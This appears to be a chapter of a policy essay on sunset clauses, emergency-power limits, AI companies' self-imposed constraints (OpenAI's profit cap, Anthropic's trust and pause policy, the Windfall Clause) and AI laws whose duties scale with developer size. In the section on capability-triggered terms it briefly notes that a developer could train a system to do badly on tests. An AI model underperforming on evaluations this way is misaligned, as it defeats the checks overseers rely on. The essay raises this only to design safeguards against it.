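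## Testing sunset clauses and emergency time limits

A sunset clause ends a law, or a power that a law grants, on a set date, much as a term limit ends a presidency. But a legislature can usually renew an expiring power, so the clause's effectiveness depends largely on how hard it is to renew the power and what happens if it lapses.

### Who has to bargain

The default on lapse is the situation that returns when a temporary power expires. People who want that default can wait for the expiry, but anyone who wants to avoid it has to gather enough votes.

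Suppose a president wants to keep a surveillance power, and the legislature has a single chamber of 100 seats. If the law is permanent, opponents need 67 votes to repeal it over the president's veto, so 34 supporters are enough to save it. If the law expires, the president needs 51 votes to renew it. With 34 to 50 supporters, then, the president keeps the power only if the law is permanent. Opponents can also trade their votes for renewal for changes to the law, such as stricter court supervision.

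This works only if they can tolerate a lapse. If a lapse would be a disaster for everyone, the president can expect them to give in.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic set a strict time limit on emergency power. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, to appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes two safeguards. A consul could not appoint himself, so consuls had a reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator also had to leave after six months, and his term could not be renewed. About ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and none broke this rule.

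The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after taking Rome with his own army, and became dictator with no end date. He later resigned by choice. Julius Caesar held several dictatorships, including one for ten years, and became dictator for life in 44 BC, shortly before his assassination.

The early dictators depended on the Senate for money and commanded citizens who went home after a campaign. Sulla's and Caesar's soldiers had served for years and looked to their general for land and other rewards. The time limit on dictators failed once a general could have an army that the Senate could not disband.

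### Sunset reviews in American states

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States, and about 35 other states followed within five years. These laws close agencies, such as occupational licensing boards, unless the legislature renews them after a review. Many states later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of time and led to the closure of few important agencies. Texas kept its system and reviews most agencies about every twelve years. Since 1977, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 others.

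The deadlines also give politicians leverage. In 2017 the Texas board that licenses doctors was due to expire. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick used the bill that would have extended it to press for a special session, where he hoped to pass an unrelated bill on transgender people's use of public toilets. He got the session and the board survived, but the toilet bill failed.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended temporary legislation in 2007. He argued that legislators often know little about a new problem when they first act on it, and that an expiry date makes them decide again once they have evidence. It also lets them correct laws they passed in a panic. Rebecca Kysar, who studied expiring tax breaks, had warned in 2006 that repeated deadlines help politicians collect donations from companies that want a renewal. Gersen's argument is especially strong for AI, because what legislators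 know about it goes out of date so quickly. Kysar's objection also applies, since AI companies can afford many rounds of donations.

### Surveillance powers

Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 215, one of the two left temporary, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed this in 2013. Section 215 lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress then renewed it in a form that ended the bulk collection. The deadline did little to restrain the programme while it was secret, but gave reformers leverage once the public knew about the collection.

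Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a more recent test. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it three times, the last time until 20 April 2026.

The House then failed to agree on a five-year extension, and Congress settled for ten days, as Nextgov's *Senate passes 10-day FISA extension after House revolt sinks long-term deal* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) describes a second extension, which moved the deadline to 12 June. On 11 June the House rejected a third extension. According to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted against it. Some of the Republicans wanted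 agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, whom Trump had chosen to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. After the deadline, Trump said he would approve a renewal only together with his election bill.

Section 702 expired on 12 June, but the surveillance continued. A special court had approved the programme for another year on 17 March 2026, and the law keeps such approvals in force even if the statute expires. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Yahoo refused to comply with a similar order in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and the court made it comply. The agencies can therefore continue the surveillance until March 2027, nine months after the lapse. After that, they will generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research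 Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). To get one, they must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

This delay removed most of the pressure to bargain. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had warned that roughly 65% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702. A month after the lapse, Roll Call reported that lawmakers were in no hurry to renew Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees tried to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought tighter limits, told Sledge that he had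 never felt so close to real reform.

Congress has therefore shown that it will miss a deadline for a power the government considers vital, but it has not shown that it will accept the consequences. The government may also try to avoid them. In June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A president who can replace an expired law with an order does not need to bargain with Congress.

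### National emergencies

American presidents get most of their emergency powers from Congress rather than the Constitution (Goitein, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, 2025). Becky Little writes in a history of these powers that a Senate committee in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over a banking crisis in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice that it continues (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

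The president can renew a national emergency, which gives the decision to the person the limit is supposed to restrain. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48 emergencies in force in early 2026, the oldest dating from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists every declaration up to June 2026, and presidents had already renewed more than 40 of those still in force. By the center's reading, one emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but Trump renewed it anyway.

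The one-year limit does end powers that presidents no longer want. Nobody renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency, for example. But most of the emergencies in force are the legal basis for sanctions on particular countries or groups, so a long list does not by itself mean that presidents have abused the Act. Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. They declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review, while the Brennan Center's list has nine from the first seven months of that term.

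The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use such votes to overrule the executive. The case was about a deportation, but the reasoning also applied to the 1976 Act, and Congress amended it in 1985. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In a 100-seat chamber, ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes 67 votes instead of 51.

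In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end the national emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. The Senate vote was 59 to 41, eight short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* reports that groups across the political spectrum support changing the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The reform would make presidents bargain with Congress again, but a president whose party controls both chambers could still get renewals year after year.

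### Making each renewal harder

Ackerman's solution is to raise the share of votes needed as an emergency goes on. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had met and considered the matter. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Each renewal after that would last two months. The first would need 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and all later ones 80%.

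South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and each later one needs 60%. Israel, by contrast, lets a simple majority renew an emergency every year, any number of times.

Suppose an emergency begins with 90 supporters in a 100-seat chamber, and support falls steadily by five votes every two months.

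| Rule | Votes needed to continue | When the emergency ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | 51, then 60, 70 and 80 | After about 6½ months |
| South Africa | 51, then 60 each time | After about 13 months |
| Israel | 51 every year | After 2 years |
| United States since *Chadha* | 34 to sustain a veto | After about 23 months |

(The Ackerman row assumes two weeks of executive action and two-month terms. The American row assumes that the president keeps renewing and that opponents end the emergency as soon as they have 67 votes.)

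Under Ackerman's rule, the emergency ends while almost three-quarters of the chamber still supports it. He intends this, and expects that no modern society will keep an 80% majority for long unless terrorists strike repeatedly. The rule also helps cautious legislators, who can vote for the emergency at first and turn against it later without looking weak. Because the executive will soon need the opposition's votes, it has a reason to use its powers carefully from the start.

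The risk is that 21 legislators could end emergency powers that the country still needs, or demand favours for their votes. A rising threshold also gives no protection against a party that holds nearly every seat. El Salvador's constitution limits the suspension of certain rights to 30 days at a time, but Bukele's party and its allies have renewed the suspension more than forty times since March 2022. After the 2024 election they held 57 of the 60 seats, enough to meet even an 80% threshold.

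Governments can also avoid a limit on emergency powers by using a different law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, South Africa declared a "state of disaster", which a minister could extend every month without a vote in parliament. It lasted more than two years, and the stricter rule on states of emergency never applied. A threshold for AI powers would therefore have to cover any law that a government might use to get the same powers.

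### Dependence and speed

AI could weaken the threat of a lapse. Suppose a government lets one company's AI system pay pensions, schedule hospitals and run air defences, under a law that expires after five years. If no one else can do this work when the law comes up for renewal, letting it expire would stop the payments and shut down the defences. The company could then get a renewal on almost any terms. It also has a reason to use the five years to make itself harder to replace.

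When a tax law lapses, officials and courts stop applying it, but an AI system operating under a lapsed law keeps running until someone cuts off its access or power. Officials may hesitate to do this if they don't know what else will fail. Making the system's credentials expire with the law would help, as it would with a president's access at the end of a term, but only if the government could manage without the system.

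Fast growth may also make a term that used to be short too long. Suppose legislators grant a power to a company with 10% of the country's computing capacity and want its share to stay below 15% until they next vote.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Longest safe term |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 years 3 months |
| 15 | 3 years 1 month |
| 50 | 11 months |
| 100 | 5½ months |

With a gap of 100 points, even the Roman dictator's six-month term would be slightly too long. Any grace period has to be shorter as well. Section 702 surveillance can continue for nine months after its statute expires, and if the capability of AI systems doubles every three months, they would become eight times as capable in that time.

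### When the safeguard expires

A sunset clause limits a power by making its holder find the votes to keep it, but on a safeguard it helps the restricted party, who only has to prevent a renewal while everyone else has to find the votes.

France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let the authorities test AI software that searches camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. The experiment was due to end in March 2025, months after the Games, but the government then sought to extend it to the end of 2027 in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The time limit meant the government had to ask parliament for the extension, though the case also shows how easily a power granted for one event can be extended to another.

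Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires some businesses and licensed professionals to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The Act was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. Unless they extend it again, this safeguard will end whether or not it has worked.

Disclosure is a modest duty, but the same design would be dangerous in a law that restrained a dominant AI actor. A company with a 10% share and a 50-point growth gap would have about 33% after three years. It would then have far more money to lobby against renewal than it had when the law passed.

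Safeguards may still need review, because a rule about today's AI may soon become useless or get in the way of something better. Legislators can require a review on a fixed date without making the rule expire. They could also let a safeguard lapse only if an independent body finds that its replacement protects people at least as well.

### Repairs

The simplest fix for powers is a shorter term. Legislators could authorise a government AI system for six months at a time and require more votes at each renewal. But frequent votes can become routine, as the yearly emergency notices have, and each deadline gives people a chance to demand unrelated favours. Short terms therefore make more sense for powers that could help someone take control of the country than for routine uses such as sorting mail. Legislators should also limit how long any approval stays valid after the law expires, perhaps to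 30 days.

A term could also end when a system reaches a set level of capability. Suppose an authorisation lasts six months or until the system can complete tasks twice as long as it could when legislators approved it, whichever comes first. If task length doubles every four months, the authorisation ends after four months, but if it doubles once a year, the authorisation lasts the full six. Capability is hard to measure reliably because a developer could delay a test or train a system to do badly on it. Independent testers should therefore run the tests on a fixed schedule, and a missed test should end the authorisation.

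Legislators can confidently refuse a renewal only if they know that the government can cope without the main system. Each agency could keep a fallback, such as a simpler system from another supplier, and enough trained staff to run it. Every few months, the agency would switch off the main system for a few days and record what failed. These drills would cost money and cause some disruption, and a short test might miss problems that take weeks to appear. But the drills would show legislators which services could be safely interrupted. An agency that failed its drill would have to reduce its dependence on the main system before asking for a renewal.

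For services that can't stop, the law could let the system keep running when its authorisation lapses but end its operator's sole control. The operator would have to hand copies of the system to, say, three independent operators, each of which would take over a third of the work. Pensions, for example, would still arrive, so legislators could refuse a renewal without hurting the public, and the original operator would have the most to lose from a lapse.

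Preparation has to start long before the deadline. By then the new operators must have computers, staff and tested copies of the system, because the old operator may not cooperate once it has lost the vote. Three copies also create more chances for theft, and three operators could collude. For a system that could help someone build weapons, it would be safer to keep one copy under guard and require several public bodies to approve each important use.

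## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

Some AI companies have written limits into their own contracts and charters. A company can do this without waiting for a legislature, and it may agree more readily before the limit requires it to give anything up. But the company, or the investors it depends on, can often remove the limit later.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) recalls that by 2019 it thought this would cost about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. So it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment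 and expected lower multiples for later ones. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch used the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after returning $1 billion.

| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
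| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap had no effect until a stake had returned a hundred times the original investment, and then it took all further returns. Like a tax on owners, it would have left the company itself as powerful as before.

OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they were in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. But in 2023 *The Economist* reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would rise to about 250-fold after five years and 620-fold after ten.

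OpenAI gave two reasons for removing the cap altogether. First, its lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's structure, which did not offer ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing the structure soon. Second, Altman wrote in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many strong competitors.

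Altman's reason is less convincing than the lawyers'. If competition keeps profits modest, few investors reach the cap and it costs them little. The cap matters mainly if one company becomes dominant, which nobody could rule out in 2025. The lawyers' account also shows that the cap was fragile because it restricted the investors whose money OpenAI needed.

The timing is also suggestive. OpenAI announced the end of the cap a few weeks after a funding round that valued it at $300 billion. It had not published its 2019 valuation, but if that was $3 billion, the first investors' stakes were now worth about 100 times what they had paid, ignoring dilution by later investors. These gains were on paper, so the nonprofit had probably never received any money from the cap.

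### What replaced the cap

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By the end of 2025, the foundation's stake and its rights to further shares were worth $167 billion, making the foundation the largest American charity by assets (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times).

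Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. (OpenAI has never published the real figure.)

| Eventual value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
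| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

(The table ignores dilution, the nonprofit's small earlier stake and the warrant described below.)

The foundation therefore does better if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if it comes to dominate the economy. A warrant makes up part of that loss by giving the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not said how much it is. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, warns that the warrant could also make the foundation favour speed over caution.

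The nonprofit's control of the company fared better than the cap. OpenAI first proposed to end that control, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

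These powers have weak points. At first, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the terms required only one of them to leave that board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once excluded AGI but now include it and run until 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

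The foundation can also give up its control. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its board decides whether to surrender its special shares. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to lose its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but has no explicit veto.

OpenAI has since taken the first step towards selling shares to the public, with a confidential filing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). If the structure lowers OpenAI's valuation, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax the terms (Gioino, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026).

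### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The clause measures profits as a fraction of world output and applies its rates in brackets, like an income tax.

Under brackets like those in their illustration, and with world output at $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output ($120 billion), 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on the part above 10%. A company with profits of $3 trillion would pay 1% of $1.08 trillion plus 20% of $1.8 trillion, or about $371 billion.

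| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $3 trillion | 2.5% | $371 billion | 12% |
| $24 trillion | 20% | $8.2 trillion | 34% |

This is a form of rising resistance. If a company grows by 50% a year by reinvesting its profits, the payment reduces its growth by about 6 percentage points in the third row and 17 in the fourth. The thresholds rise with world output, so they stay current when the whole economy speeds up.

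The legal basis is the power of American companies to give to charity. Delaware, where most large ones are incorporated, allows reasonable gifts, and its courts seldom second-guess directors who expect some benefit in return, such as goodwill. A promise of a future gift is usually unenforceable on its own, so the company would have to sign a contract that gives it something in exchange. The payments might still be too large to count as reasonable. In 1969 a Delaware court used the limit on tax-deductible gifts as a guide to what is reasonable. That limit is now 10% of a company's taxable income, and the company in the third row would exceed it. The company could argue that the promise was reasonable when it signed the contract, because such large profits were then very unlikely.

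A more basic objection is that a company can avoid the clause by reinvesting all its revenue, just as it can avoid a tax on profits. It could also move its best AI system to an affiliate that never signed. A company that does earn a tenth of world output might also refuse to pay. Suing would take years, and the company could offer the beneficiaries a smaller sum to drop the case. Companies that sign may find it harder to raise money than rivals that don't, though a clause that takes 12% of enormous profits should worry investors less than OpenAI's cap did.

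Korinek and Lockwood's work on taxation partly supports the idea. Many windfall profits would be rents, which they want to tax heavily. But the clause is based on the size of profits, not the rate of return. A company with $24 trillion of capital and an ordinary 5% return would reach the 1% threshold without earning any rents. Korinek and Lockwood's windfall tax avoids this problem because it starts at a set rate of return, and it doesn't depend on companies volunteering.

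No leading AI developer has announced signing a windfall clause. In a related step, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, and each of its seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. These fractions stay the same however dominant the company becomes.

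### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's best-known limit concerns who controls the company. It created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust could at first select only a few directors, but its share of the board was to grow to a majority (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

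The trust did gain the right to fill four of the seven board seats. But in early October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of those four seats had been empty since May. The trust had chosen three of the remaining six directors and the shareholders had chosen the other three. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust had no working majority until the trustees filled the empty seat.

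Shareholders may also be able to remove the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and never showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to Gioino, a supermajority of investors can end the trust and dismiss its directors. Fried considers this "kill switch" a strength, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for safety without going too far. The trust would then moderate ordinary decisions, but it would be a weak barrier if the right decision were to stop a very profitable project.

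Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, keeps the trust's board majority but gives the founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders together own about 10% of the company. If they honour their pledges, they will own about 2% but keep the same voting power. The special share has no expiry date and disappears only after their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders leave.

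The founders may guard the mission better than outside investors would. But they also run the company, so this arrangement does more to protect the company from investors than to protect other people from the company.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that worked like an automatic limit. It set levels of dangerous capability, and if a model reached one before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause. The limit depended on the results of capability tests, but the company ran the tests, judged the results and enforced the rule itself.

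The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for helping with biological and chemical weapons. But shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some employees who already had access to the company's systems.

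In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. The new policy promised regular public reports on risk. It still included a commitment to delay development, but only if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the October filing, where the company accepts outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but wants any measures to slow AI development to apply across the industry.

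Kaplan's argument is reasonable for dangers that any developer could cause, since a pause by one company leaves the others free to cause them. It is weaker for concentrated power, because a pause that lets rivals catch up with the leader does what a limit on a dominant AI actor should do. The remaining commitment applies to a leading company only if that company acknowledges that it is in the lead.

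Critics doubt that Anthropic would accept a costly delay. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and notes that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic has also replaced fixed thresholds, which acted as a trigger, with judgement. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that danger could then build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

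### Do voluntary limits give way before they bind?

The evidence only partly supports the general rule these histories suggest, that companies loosen voluntary limits before the limits require any sacrifice. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter found only three companies that had ever given people charged with protecting a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

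| Limit | Did it restrain anyone? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Yes, in 2021 | The parent company, Unilever, overrode them in 2022 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | For a few days in 2023 | It reversed its dismissal of Altman |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Probably not | Removed in 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | It led to safeguards, but to no known pause | Mostly withdrawn in 2026 |
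| Anthropic's trust | No public test yet | Still in place |

Only the cap and the promise to pause ended before they had their main effect. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI acted but lost. Ben & Jerry's directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, but after boycotts and lawsuits Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel. OpenAI's board gave in when nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that AI start-ups are especially exposed to such pressure because they depend on scarce talent and on large technology companies' resources.

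Five limits at three companies are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Limits that work also attract less attention than those that fail.

Older industries provide counterexamples. In Denmark, foundations have controlled several large companies for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after a disagreement over the board, the company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chair took over. Danish law prevents founders from taking back what they gave, and a public authority must approve changes to a foundation's purpose. The owners of the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a purpose trust in 2022, but that arrangement has had little time to be tested.

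Control by a foundation can therefore constrain a company, even one that sells shares to the public. But it determines who runs the company without limiting how large it can become. Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, was for a time the most valuable company in Europe.

Investors also seem to object less to unusual control arrangements than to a cap on their returns. Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, despite the trust, while OpenAI's investors insisted on uncapped shares. A voluntary limit on growth or profit would need an outside enforcer to withstand pressure from investors. The company could give a public body or an independent charity a contractual right to veto any change to the limit, and sign the contract before it needs its next large investment.

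## Designing duties that grow with an AI actor's share

A law can impose a burden that increases with an AI company's share, which companies have been reluctant to keep up voluntarily. Its drafters have to choose a measure of share, set the brackets, choose the burden, decide how quickly it takes effect and close loopholes. They can start from the AI safety laws that several governments have passed since 2024, which already sort developers by size.

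### The thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and must consider criteria that include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*).

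Under California's SB 53, a model is a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its developer owes the fullest duties if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York has replaced its own test of a developer's size with the same $500 million threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

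| Law | Trigger for the fullest duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report risks and incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York | The same | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
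| Illinois | The same | Similar, with a yearly audit | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Federal draft | Largely the same | Similar, with an audit every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

These laws aim to prevent accidents and misuse, and they impose their extra duties all at once. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification, risk assessment and incident reporting among these duties, none of which slows a developer's growth. A company that meets the criteria for the extra duties owes the same ones whether it has 5% of the world's computing power or 50%.

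The state penalties even shrink relative to revenue as a company grows. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The European maximum, by contrast, rises in proportion to turnover. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. But neither system charges a company for being large if it obeys the rules.

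Fixed thresholds also catch more and more companies far behind the leader. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count, California's law would cover only two developers, OpenAI and xAI. Google and Anthropic are absent, which suggests that public estimates miss many of the largest training runs. Epoch AI, whose data CSIS used, has elsewhere identified 33 models at or above 10^25. It often has to infer a model's training compute from benchmark scores because developers don't report it.

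Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had made no commitment by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In California, a state department will recommend new definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Both systems require a new decision for each update, whereas a threshold set as a share of the world total would adjust automatically.

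### Choosing the measure

Legislators could base the brackets on at least four quantities.

| Measure | How well it tracks power | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power | Well, because it includes internal use and determines how many AI systems can run at once | Rent through other companies, or hide chips |
| Share of AI revenue | Poorly, if a company keeps its best system for itself | Bundle AI with other products, or give it away to gain users |
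| Lead over the next-best model | Well, if testers can examine unreleased models | Delay tests, or train a model to do badly on them |
| Share of critical services | Well, because a company that can switch off hospitals can make demands | Sell through resellers |

A company's total computing power is the best main measure. Existing laws instead count the computation used to train a single model. Developers can now train small models that perform nearly as well as much larger ones, and CSIS warns that such models could escape a training threshold. Total computing power is harder to disguise, and it limits what a company can do with all its models together.

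The measure misses differences in software. If a company has 25% of the world's computing power, but its algorithms do twice as much with each chip as everyone else's, it effectively has 40%. A large lead over the next-best model, as measured by independent testers, could therefore move a company up one bracket.

The law must also specify whether computing power counts toward the share of the company that owns it or the company that uses it. tbreak, citing a Financial Times report on Epoch AI's figures, puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at about 25%. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead among owners at the end of 2025 to its self-designed chips. But Google divides its chips between its AI developer Google DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, according to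 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, so a law that counted only ownership would assign them almost no share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world total at the end of 2025.

The simplest solution is to calculate both shares and apply the larger one. Some chips would then count towards both an owner and a tenant, which is reasonable because each has some control over them. The tenant decides what the chips do, and the owner can end the contract.

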